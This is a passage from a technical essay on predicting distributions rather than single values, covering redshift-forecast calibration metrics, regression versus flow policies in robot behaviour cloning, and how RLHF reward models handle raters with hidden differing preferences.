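apart from sampling error. G(Z) is the galaxy's PIT value, the predicted probability of a redshift at or below the true one. The PIT histogram of trainZ is therefore flat by construction.

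trainZ beat all eleven real methods on the PIT-based measures. One of these is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a uniform distribution. *MAHA-z* (2026), which presents a newer redshift method, treats a distance below 0.02 as excellent and one above 0.05 as a sign that the predictions should not be taken at face value. With this many galaxies, sampling error would give trainZ a distance of about 0.004.

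Among the methods that use the galaxy's data, ANNz2, FlexZBoost and GPz came closest to trainZ's PIT results, all within about a factor of two. ANNz2 had an advantage because its training partly optimised this kind of measure. GPz is a Gaussian process with input-dependent noise, so it gives each galaxy a single bell curve. Where other methods predicted several peaks, GPz widened its curve to cover them all. The models with the best PIT results therefore included trainZ, which uses no information about the galaxy, and GPz, which cannot represent two peaks.

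### The conditional density loss

Schmidt and colleagues also used a measure that exposes trainZ. Let f(z | x) be the true distribution of redshifts among galaxies with measurements x, and q(z | x) the predicted one. The conditional density loss is the squared difference between them, averaged over galaxies:

L = E[∫ (f(z | X) − q(z | X))² dz].

Nobody knows f, but expanding the square gives three terms:

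L = E[∫ q(z | X)² dz] − 2E[q(Z | X)] + a constant.

The constant does not depend on the model, and the other two terms can be estimated from the test set. The second term needs only the predicted density at each galaxy's true redshift, because averaging over true redshifts is the same as averaging over f. The first term penalises narrow distributions and the second rewards density at the true redshift, so a narrow forecast scores well only if it is usually correct.

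For trainZ, q is the same overall distribution g for every galaxy. The two terms become ∫g² − 2∫g², so the score is −∫g², which came to −0.83. Correct bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.03 would score about −9.4. trainZ scores worse because its distribution is much wider than the uncertainty that remains for most galaxies once their colours are known.

The table ranks the methods by this loss, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of galaxies with a PIT value below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which should be 0.02%.

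| Method | Conditional density loss | Extreme PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | −10.60 | 2.02% |
| CMNN | −10.43 | 0.34% |
| GPz | −9.93 | 0.58% |
| TPZ | −9.55 | 1.30% |
| Delight | −8.33 | 0.06% |
| SkyNet | −7.89 | 0.01% |
| BPZ | −7.82 | 1.92% |
| EAZY | −7.07 | 1.54% |
| ANNz2 | −6.88 | 2.65% |
| METAPhoR | −6.28 | 2.29% |
| LePhare | −1.66 | 4.86% |
| trainZ | −0.83 | 0.02% |

ANNz2, one of the best real methods on PIT, ranks ninth on this loss. FlexZBoost ranks first, but its settings were tuned to minimise the loss, and it gave almost no probability to the true redshift for about 2% of galaxies. Because of the unknown constant, its score of −10.60 also does not show how close it came to a perfect forecast.

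Log loss and CRPS, like the conditional density loss, score each forecast against that galaxy's own redshift. Both are strictly proper and would penalise trainZ, so Schmidt and colleagues overstate the case when they write that they know of no metric other than the conditional density loss for individual predictions when the true distributions are unknown. Polsterer and colleagues had already recommended CRPS to astronomers. The conditional density loss has a practical advantage over log loss here, because a single galaxy with zero predicted density at its true redshift makes the log loss infinite.

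### What a flat PIT histogram guarantees

The 90% interval from trainZ contains 90% of the test redshifts. It is a correct forecast for a randomly chosen galaxy whose colours the forecaster has not seen. trainZ is also auto-calibrated, because it gives every galaxy the same distribution and the outcomes follow that distribution. But for a particular galaxy with known colours, the same interval can be far too wide or miss the plausible redshifts altogether.

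Good calibration averaged over many cases therefore does not show that any single prediction is reliable. *Preliminary Report on Mantis Shrimp* (2024), which describes a model that estimates redshifts from images, gives the same warning about PIT. QICE has the same weakness, and so does checking a survey's total redshift distribution, which astronomers often estimate by adding up the predictions for individual galaxies. trainZ reproduces that total almost perfectly, and *Beyond Point Photo-z Estimates* (2026) cautions that an accurate total does not mean the individual distributions are reliable.

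A stricter test checks the PIT histogram separately within groups of galaxies. *Beyond Point Photo-z Estimates* groups them by the median of each galaxy's predicted redshift distribution. Its model was worst calibrated at low redshift, so the method applies a separate correction in each group. *DEmP2026* (2026) uses 64 groups, defined by the width of the predicted distribution and the galaxy's brightness. Some miscalibration remained within narrow ranges of predicted redshift, and a second correction, applied in eleven such ranges, removed it.

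The groups have to depend on the inputs, not only on the model's output. All of trainZ's predictions have the same median and width, so grouping by either would put every galaxy in one group, and trainZ would pass again. It would fail if galaxies were grouped by brightness, because bright galaxies tend to be closer and their PIT values would therefore be too low.

*Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) goes further and trains a second model to estimate the distribution of PIT values at each input, then uses that estimate to reshape each predicted distribution. In a synthetic test where the data had shifted since training, it was the only method tested with roughly correct coverage at every input. The second model still has to learn from galaxies with similar measurements, so the method can't be used to certify predictions where there are few of them.

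### An easy test for a single bell curve

GPz came third of twelve even on the conditional density loss. A likely explanation is that the simulation contained few galaxies with two widely separated redshifts. The loss does penalize a missing peak. In the invented hormone data, the best single bell curve scores −0.05, which is worse than the true two-peaked distribution's −0.14.

Schmidt and colleagues had to leave out all galaxies above redshift 2 because of an error in their simulated colours. They acknowledge that this removed most of the confusion between the Lyman and Balmer breaks. A milder ambiguity remained near redshift 1.4, where a different break, at 400 nanometres, falls between two of the colour bands. Many methods, including GPz, predicted too many galaxies there. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that one bell curve is enough for a deep survey, though it is still good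 evidence about PIT.

In a follow-up, *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026) fitted a normalizing flow to a newer simulation and drew their galaxies from the flow, whose density gives the true redshift distribution for any set of colours. On the conditional density loss, trainZ again did far worse than the four real methods. When the training set lacked many high-redshift galaxies, trainZ's PIT values shifted upwards, so its good calibration depended on having a representative training set.

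Some measures were unreliable even though the true distributions were known. Crafford and colleagues computed the largest gap between the predicted and true cumulative distributions for each galaxy, and trainZ scored slightly better on this measure than the real methods. If the true distribution is narrow and a narrow prediction lies just beside it, the gap is close to its maximum of one, however small the error in redshift. A very broad prediction usually has a smaller gap. trainZ scored worst on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability would have to move to turn the prediction into the true distribution.

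### The first Rubin data

Zhang, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1*, tested eight algorithms on the observatory's first released images. They trained on 6,778 galaxies and tested on 2,905. They took the peak of each predicted distribution as the estimate and counted it as an outlier if its error exceeded 0.15(1 + z). They summarize the outlier rate as around 10%, but the algorithms' individual rates ranged from 11.7% for FlexZBoost to 20.4% for GPz.

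The PIT curves of the eight algorithms broadly followed the ideal line, although some methods, including CMNN, were overconfident and two were skewed. Calibration was again fairly good on average, which hid large differences between the methods.

Predicting a single bell curve is unlikely to fully explain GPz's last place. CMNN also predicts a single bell in this software, yet its outlier rate of 14.5% was better than that of five of the other seven methods. The bell shape may still contribute, because a bell that covers an ambiguous galaxy's two peaks is highest between them.

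The two template-fitting methods gave redshift estimates below 0.5 for some galaxies with redshifts between 1.5 and 3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these methods misidentified the Lyman break as the Balmer break. Adding near-infrared brightness measurements from the Euclid space telescope considerably reduced FlexZBoost's errors above redshift 1.2. As with the hormone data, recording more covariates removed some of the ambiguity.

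These outlier rates could be too high or too low for the survey as a whole. About 3% of the reference redshifts are probably wrong, which inflates the rates. But the test galaxies are much brighter than most in the catalogue, and every method did worse on faint galaxies.

### Several peaks as a warning sign

If ambiguous galaxies cause many of the outliers, a survey could use the predicted distribution to find and remove them. Luo and colleagues tried this with a mixture density network of ten bell curves, tested on 28,640 galaxies from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. Their confidence score is the predicted probability close to the mean m:

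confidence = ∫ q(z | x) dz, from m − 0.05(1 + m) to m + 0.05(1 + m).

The score is near zero when the mean falls in a gap between peaks, and low when there is one very broad peak. Removing the 4.1% of galaxies with a score below 0.05 reduced the outlier rate from 6.5% to 3.4%, which implies that about four fifths of the removed galaxies were outliers. Part of this reduction occurred because Luo and colleagues used the mean as their estimate, so a galaxy with two distant peaks was almost certain to be an outlier, even if one of the peaks was exactly right.

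They compared this with an earlier Bayesian neural network that predicts a single bell curve for each galaxy, and they removed the galaxies with the widest curves. The figures below are per 1,000 galaxies, calculated from their percentages.

| | Mixture, confidence score | Single bell, width |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers before filtering | 65 | 79 |
| Galaxies removed | 76 | 77 |
| Outliers removed | 46 | 48 |
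| Outliers remaining | 19 | 31 |

The two filters removed almost the same number of outliers. The mixture network ended with fewer mainly because it started with fewer, and that seems to be due to an extra set of inputs, the measurement error of each brightness, rather than to its peaks. Without those inputs, it started with 77 outliers per 1,000, about the same as the single-bell network. A wide bell curve can thus be a useful warning even when its centre is wrong.

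A prediction with only one peak can also be wrong. Crafford and colleagues trained FlexZBoost on about 2,100 bright galaxies, a sample far too small and too unrepresentative for the task. Many of its predictions were inaccurate, but few had the multiple peaks that might have served as a warning.

Filtering also removes more galaxies at some distances than at others. Luo and colleagues found that most of the removed galaxies had redshifts near 1.2, near 2.1 or between 2.6 and 3.5. Any analysis that relies on the number of galaxies at each distance has to correct for this.

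### How outliers affect cosmology

The Rubin survey will measure weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. Cosmologists sort the galaxies into redshift bins to follow how the distribution of matter has changed over time. They usually allow for redshift errors by letting the mean redshift of each bin shift slightly, but this shift cannot reproduce a separate group of galaxies at the wrong distance.

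In *Taking the Weight Off*, Mill, Leonard and colleagues (2025) simulated such a group by replacing 5% of the galaxies in the nearest bin used for lensing with galaxies centred on redshift 3.2. If the rest of the bin had a mean redshift of 0.4, for instance, this would raise the bin's mean by 0.14, while the shifts expected in the analysis were about 0.004.

The estimates of the density of matter and of how strongly it clumps were wrong by up to 1.8 standard deviations. The estimate of how the natural alignment of neighbouring galaxies changes with redshift was wrong by more than 8 standard deviations. Slightly off-centre prior assumptions caused an error of about 1 standard deviation even without outliers, so the outliers do not account for all of the 1.8.

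Mill and colleagues then compared the data with simulations from the fitted model. The parts that involved the contaminated bin fitted badly, and reducing their weight to a twentieth brought the cosmological errors below 1 standard deviation. The bad fit was obvious in data without noise but harder to recognise once they added realistic noise. They also placed one group of outliers in one bin, while a real survey will probably have several groups spread over many bins.

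## Robots that imitate people: a case where several peaks mattered less than expected

In behaviour cloning, a robot learns a task from recordings of people doing it. Each training example pairs an observation o, such as a camera image or the robot's joint positions, with the action a that the demonstrator took. The trained network, called a policy, predicts an action for each new observation. Many policies learn by squared-error regression, which trains them to predict the conditional mean of a given o. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, following that mean can send the robot straight into it.

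Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, call realistic action distributions "inherently multi-modal" and avoid predicting actions directly. Their method estimates how close each candidate action would bring the robot to its goal, then picks the best one. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 85% of pushing trials and 60% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 70% and 30% for a regression policy. The gap may not come from regression averaging different correct actions, because a policy that can represent several correct actions scored the same as regression on both tasks.

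### Why diffusion policies were expected to win

Several groups designed policies that could represent more than one correct action. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to assign an energy to every possible action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest energy. For a single observation, several actions can be low points. This policy beat the ordinary one on all the real-world tasks, by an order of magnitude on a precise insertion task. Florence and colleagues argued that such models are better at approximating functions that jump or have several values. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) argued similarly from a block-pushing task, where rival policies kept switching between two ways of pushing the blocks.

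Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim in *Diffusion Policy*. They used a diffusion model to generate a short sequence of future actions from noise, and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks. They called the ability to express multi-modal distributions "one of its key advantages", and illustrated it with Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can go round either side. The diffusion policy took both routes across different runs, but kept to one within each run.

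That illustration compares the diffusion policy with a mixture of bell curves, the energy-based policy and Behavior Transformers. All three can also represent several peaks, so beating them does not show that diffusion succeeds because it can represent several peaks. That argument is still common in 2026. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) credits diffusion with solving the averaging problem, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) illustrates the problem with a driver who may turn left or right at an intersection.

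### Regression and flow on the same networks

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured generative policies by giving them better networks. They compared regression with flow matching, a relative of diffusion, on 28 benchmarks. To train a flow, they mixed each action with random noise z,

Iₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·z,

and had the network predict the direction a − z from Iₜ, t and the observation. To act, the flow policy draws a random z and follows the predicted direction in nine steps. Training uses squared error, which averages the possible directions, but as *MARS Policy* (2026) explains, the random starting point still lets the policy produce different actions for the same observation.

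For regression, Pan and colleagues trained the same networks to predict the action directly, with the noise and t set to zero. The table gives success rates on some of the tasks where the policy receives positions instead of images. Each score is for the best of three network designs.

| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Square, demonstrators of mixed skill | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Push-T | 0.95 | 0.98 |
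| Kitchen, all four subtasks | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of the 28 benchmarks. These were tasks that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang. Push-T and Kitchen, which researchers usually describe as multi-modal, showed almost no difference. Flow led on Transport with some inputs, but with camera images regression had the better top score, both for skilled demonstrators (0.94 against 0.84) and for demonstrators of mixed skill (0.40 against 0.32). On Tool-Hang with images, flow scored 0.78 and regression 0.44.

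Regression and flow also gave similar results with π₀, a large pretrained robot model. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on LIBERO, a collection of 130 tasks with written instructions. On the hardest group of tasks, regression succeeded 78.0% of the time and flow 81.6%. On another group, regression did slightly better.

### Three tests for several peaks

Flow still had a clear lead on Tool-Hang, and several peaks might have been the reason. Pan and colleagues tested this in three ways.

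They first drew many actions from the flow policy at states where two choices should be equally good, such as a position on the T-shaped block's axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster at each state. On Push-T, every sampled path went round the same side of the block, unlike in Chi and colleagues' illustration. This test shows what the flow learned, which may differ from what the demonstrators did. For Kitchen and Tool-Hang, it also relies on t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances.

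The second test replaced the flow's random action with the mean of 64 samples. If half the samples went left and half right, the mean would run into the block. The success rate fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang. A regression policy trained to predict the mean action had a success rate of only 0.58 on Tool-Hang, so averaging the flow's actions reduced success far less than switching to regression did.

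The third test removed disagreement between demonstrators. Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy, always started it from z = 0 so that it gave one fixed action for each observation, and recorded its successful runs as a new training set. On Tool-Hang, flow still beat regression with these data, by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 with the original human data.

Several peaks therefore cannot fully explain the flow's advantage. But the gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.08, which is more than the "slight narrowing" Pan and colleagues describe. Some of the flow's advantage may come from disagreement in the human data. Alternatively, a network's actions may be smoother than a person's and so easier for regression to copy.

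A further experiment supports the second possibility. Pan and colleagues made the artificial demonstrator pause at random, so that moving and waiting were both correct responses to the same observation. If disagreement between demonstrations were the main problem for regression, the pauses should have increased the flow model's lead. Averaged over the best scores of the three network designs, the lead was 0.13 with pauses and 0.17 without.

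### Why the data rarely show two actions at one input

Training with squared error makes a network predict the conditional mean when there are many examples at each input, or when the network is too smooth to tell neighbouring inputs apart. Robot data seldom meet either condition. One common version of Kitchen has 30 input variables, and dividing each into just two ranges gives 2³⁰ cells, or about a billion, for a dataset of 566 demonstrations. This count exaggerates the problem because the real positions occupy only a small part of the space, but two demonstrators will still rarely be in nearly the same position and do different things.

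The network can then fit a function that switches quickly from left to right as the observation changes. No training example forces it to predict the midpoint. Regression policies on Kitchen completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did, even though a regression policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Small differences in the observations were enough to produce different orders.

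Pan and colleagues prove a limit on how much computing an action in several steps can help flow learn such quick switches when the actions at each observation have a single peak of a standard kind. If the flow's predicted direction changes at a rate of at most L as the observation changes, then for a bell curve with variance v the final action changes at a rate of at most L√(1 + v). For actions scaled to a variance of at most one, the extra steps can therefore raise the maximum rate by no more than about 41%. In their measurements, the regression policies were more sensitive to small changes in the observation than the flow policies, with average rates of 0.90 against 0.45 on Push-T and 1.71 against 1.41 on Tool-Hang.

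Robots also choose a new action every few steps. If a policy predicts an action near the midpoint while the obstacle is still far away, a small error moves the robot slightly to one side, which makes the next observation less ambiguous.

### A two-step policy that matches flow

Pan and colleagues attribute the flow's advantage to two features of its training. The network computes an action in several steps and learns the correct answer at each one, and it learns from inputs with added noise. To test this, they built a policy with both features that does not learn a distribution. They call it the minimal iterative policy, or MIP. Its loss for each example is

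(π(o, 0, 0) − a)² + (π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a)²,

where π is the network and the last input tells it which step it is on. The first term is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to recover the action from a slightly shrunken and noisy copy. To act, MIP makes a first prediction â₀ = π(o, 0, 0) and then refines it to π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9). It adds no noise at this stage, so each observation leads to exactly one action.

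On Tool-Hang, MIP's best score was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for flow. On Transport, flow scored higher with skilled demonstrators (0.88 to 0.80), and MIP scored higher with mixed ones (0.62 to 0.52). MIP needs two network evaluations, while flow needs nine. MIP needed both the added noise and a correct answer to learn from at the first step. On Tool-Hang, it scored 0.80 on average over the three designs, while a two-step policy scored 0.54 without the noise and 0.42 without the first-step answer. A one-step policy with noise also scored 0.54.

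This is good evidence that a policy need not learn a distribution to do well on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that averaging was never a problem, because MIP's second step can correct an average. Suppose the two right actions are −1 and 1, and the first step predicts 0.05, almost the midpoint. The second step receives this prediction shrunk to 0.045. After shrinking and noise, an action of 1 is more than 3,000 times as likely as −1 to produce that value, so an ideal network would output almost exactly 1. A real network may not respond this way, because such inputs hardly ever occur in training. But in an illustration from Pan and colleagues, the flow's paths on Push-T collide with the block when the flow takes few steps and go round the side when it takes more.

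Pan and colleagues describe the benefit more generally as staying close to the kinds of action experts take. They moved the robot slightly off the demonstrated path and checked how well a combination of expert actions from similar states could reproduce the policy's action. Flow and MIP did better than regression on this measure. The researchers do not know why, and a simplified mathematical model they analysed did not explain it.

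The error on held-out demonstrations did not predict success. With one of the network designs on Tool-Hang, regression had a squared error of 0.084 and succeeded 18% of the time. A three-step flow had a higher error, 0.092, but succeeded 72% of the time. With one step, the same flow had an error of 0.093 and succeeded 6% of the time.

### Tasks where averaging does fail

Pan and colleagues do not claim that regression can handle every task. In a toy example with two actions for the same observation, their regression model predicts an action midway between them, while the flow model learns both. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other data and on a real robot.

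They first estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain at each state. For a given state, they collected similar states from other demonstrations, fitted a mixture of bell curves to the states and the actions that followed, and counted the peaks that held at least 2.5% of the probability. On four artificial tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the estimates were almost exactly right. The robot benchmarks had far fewer peaks:

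| Dataset | Average peaks, next 10 actions | Average peaks, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

These averages can hide a few important decisions, since an average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of states have two peaks. The method also needs several similar states to find a second peak, so sparse data can make the demonstrators look more consistent than they are. When Datres and colleagues accepted only closer matches, the estimate for Kitchen fell to exactly 1.00. Their result therefore supports Pan and colleagues' claim about what the data contain, but it doesn't show that people would always act the same way in the same state.

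Regression was again competitive in simulation. It succeeded on 93.6% of LIBERO trials, compared with 92.3% for flow, and on 57.7% of Meta-World trials, compared with 34.1% for flow. Flow did better on Push-T. In the block-pushing task, the regression policy used both demonstrated orders almost equally often.

The result was very different for the tissue-grasping task, in which demonstrators used a surgical robot to grasp tissue in one of two ways. The average of the two led into a delicate area that the robot had to avoid. The regression policy entered that area in all 20 trials. The flow succeeded in 19 and used both ways equally often. Another policy learned only one way and still succeeded in 17, so a policy could do well without learning both ways, as long as it avoided the average. With so few trials, 17 and 19 successes are too close to show a difference between the two policies.

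Regression also failed every trial on the four artificial tasks, where the policy saw one image and had to plan all 60 steps at once, so it could not correct a middle course after a small deviation. The flow succeeded almost every time with two or four routes, but only 47% and 41% of the time with 16. It had learned nearly all the routes, but many of its paths fell between them. Datres and colleagues prove that a flow can reach many separate actions only if its output changes very quickly with the starting noise, which common methods for stabilising training tend to prevent.

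Real driving falls between these cases. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested each steering policy three times on a road with three side roads. The regression policy swerved towards the side road 89% of the time, compared with 33% for a mixture density network and between 39% and 66% for the other policies that can represent several peaks. Each policy passed a side road only nine times, so the exact rates are uncertain. The policies that swerved less did not need fewer safety-driver interventions overall, probably because so little of the route offered a choice.

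At an intersection, the missing covariate is often the destination. *Diffusion-2BC* reports that a basic diffusion policy could represent both left and right turns but drove inconsistently in a city when it had no route to follow. Giving the policy the route would remove much of the ambiguity, just as recording sex does in the hormone example. LIBERO's written instructions similarly reduce ambiguity by telling the robot which task to do.

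### Acting well and predicting a distribution

A robot needs only one action that works, as with Bishop's two-joint arm, while a forecast has to cover every possible outcome. If demonstrators go left and right equally often, a policy that always goes left can succeed every time, even though it would predict only half of their choices correctly.

The worse policy can have the lower squared error, which is the usual measure. As with the hormone levels, picking one of two equally likely answers at random has a higher expected squared error than always predicting the midpoint, but here only the midpoint steers the robot into the obstacle.

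When data are sparse, the network may therefore predict one side with great confidence because the nearest demonstrator happened to go that way, rather than predict a midpoint that nobody chooses. This does no harm when the robot acts, but an error bar around that action would leave out the other side. Pan and colleagues measured success and the error of single predicted actions, and neither measure tests whether a predicted distribution is right. Their results support trying regression for robot control, but they don't justify trusting a normal error bar around its output.

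The distribution matters more when somebody else makes the choice. A self-driving car can choose which side of an obstacle to take but has no control over the driver in front. If that driver may turn either way, a plan that allows only for the average direction is unsafe.

An operator may also want to choose among several ways to do a task. *MOSS* (2026) assigns different parts of a flow's starting noise to different behaviours, so the choice of noise determines which one the robot performs. In its experiments, this gave better control than feeding the name of the behaviour directly into the network.

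Datres and colleagues leave open how often large collections of real robot data contain conflicting actions. Pan and colleagues have not tested whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining or for policies that continue to learn by trial and error. With more demonstrations of the same situations, two people would be more likely to act differently at nearly the same observation, and regression would then start to average their actions.

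## Reward models trained on people who disagree

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. A network called a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. The reward model gives each answer a single score even if raters want different things. The missing covariate is whatever made them choose differently, such as who they are or what instructions they received.

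### A score plus random noise

Let r(a) be the score of answer a. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal scores give each response a 50% predicted chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices, which is log(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) when a rater picks a over b.

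Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the same model in terms of utility, meaning how much an answer is worth to a rater:

U(a) = r(a) + e, where e is standard Gumbel noise.

The Gumbel distribution has a single, slightly skewed peak and a standard deviation of about 1.28. The rater picks the answer with the higher U, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has exactly the distribution that gives the formula above. Bradley–Terry is therefore an additive-noise model with fixed noise. The main difference from ordinary regression is that we observe only which of two U values is larger, not the values themselves.

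The model can represent disagreement only by moving scores closer together. If half the raters strongly prefer answer a and half strongly prefer answer b, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if every rater had no preference.

### Student aid and the missing income

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing covariate "hidden context". In the paper's example, a company's chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes.

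In this invented example, the grant information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student, who loses a little time. The ordinary answer is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of the grant information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so it should score higher than the ordinary answer. But 80% of the comparisons favour the ordinary answer, so the grant information scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

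If users had reported their utilities as numbers, squared-error regression would have learned the correct average, 1.2. The company needs the mean here, whereas in the hormone example the mean was a level that almost nobody had.

Comparisons alone cannot determine average utility. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average utility would be −0.4, yet every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no method that gives each answer a fixed score can always order answers by average utility.

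Their proof assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. If people choose more consistently when they care more, comparisons contain some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies those utilities by a number β. With one comparison per user, every method has some population on which it achieves no more than about 2/β of the best achievable average utility. At β = 5, this limit is about 40%, even though a user with the strongest possible preference picks the answer they prefer 99.3% of the time.

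For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It trains the chatbot to win comparisons against any alternative chatbot, without giving answers scores. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much real users lose.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of all pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for each answer.

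Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This means that, for every answer a,

average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = average over b of P(a beats b).

The right side is the Borda count. The left side is an increasing function of r(a), and it is the same function for every answer if we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. So an answer with a higher Borda count gets a higher score.

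*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all their comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Green over blue | 40% | 22% |

Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score although most people prefer blue to red. No three scores can reproduce the actual shares. Red always beats green, which requires a large gap between their scores, but red and green do equally well against blue, which requires their scores to be equal. More data would not help, because the model is misspecified.

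If green were not an option, blue would win. The three people who like blue could also make it win by pretending to rank red last. And if they like blue much more than the other colours, blue has the highest average utility. So Bradley–Terry can choose the wrong answer even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with higher average utility.

Later work has confirmed the Borda result but narrowed where it applies. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo, whose work long predates RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

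However, many developers first replace the labels for each pair with the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then rank answers by how many majority contests each one wins, which would put blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair, although one person's choice may not match what most people prefer. Real reward models are also restricted in the scores they can give. Halpern and colleagues describe a constructed case in which a model whose score is a linear function of fixed features ranks two answers in the wrong order, even though every rater agrees on which is better.

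### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which Bradley–Terry puts answers in the order of their average utility. Write the utility of answer a to a rater with hidden context z as

u(a, z) = average utility of a + ε(a).

Under a mild technical condition, the two orders agree if the deviations ε(a) are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. That distribution need not be Gumbel. It could have two peaks, for example, and the order would still be right.

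The student-aid example violates the condition because the ordinary answer has the same value for everyone, while the grant information has one of two very different values, depending on the person. When ranking answers, a difference in noise between them matters more than the number of peaks.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer. In the bell-curve form, the network outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a). When a rater picks a over b, the loss is

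−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

In the categorical form, the network gives a probability pᵢ(a) to each of n evenly spaced utility values uᵢ. The loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b) wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Like TabPFN's buckets, this form can represent several peaks. Both losses treat the two utilities as independent, although the same rater judges both answers.

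The tests used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When both sets are mixed, the instruction each rater received is a missing covariate. To measure its effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the share of variance that the answers themselves explain:

r² = Var(μ(a)) / (Var(μ(a)) + E[s(a)²]).

For the categorical form, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distribution.

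| Training labels | Bell curve | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both forms of the model, r² is lowest for the mixed labels, as it should be. But r² for the mixed labels under the bell curve equals r² for harmlessness alone under the categorical form. So r² can be used to compare datasets under one form of the model, but no single value indicates that a covariate is missing.

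### Scoring by a low quantile

With a predicted distribution, we can also score replies cautiously, by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose half the raters judge helpfulness and give a harmful reply 10 on average, while the other half judge harmlessness and give it 0. Both groups give a safe reply 4 on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The harmful reply has the higher mean, 5 against 4, but the 1st percentile of its fitted bell curve is −6.9, against 1.7 for the safe reply.

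Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Model and labels | Score used | Harmful reply preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
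| Standard, mixed | single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mixed | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, mixed | 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
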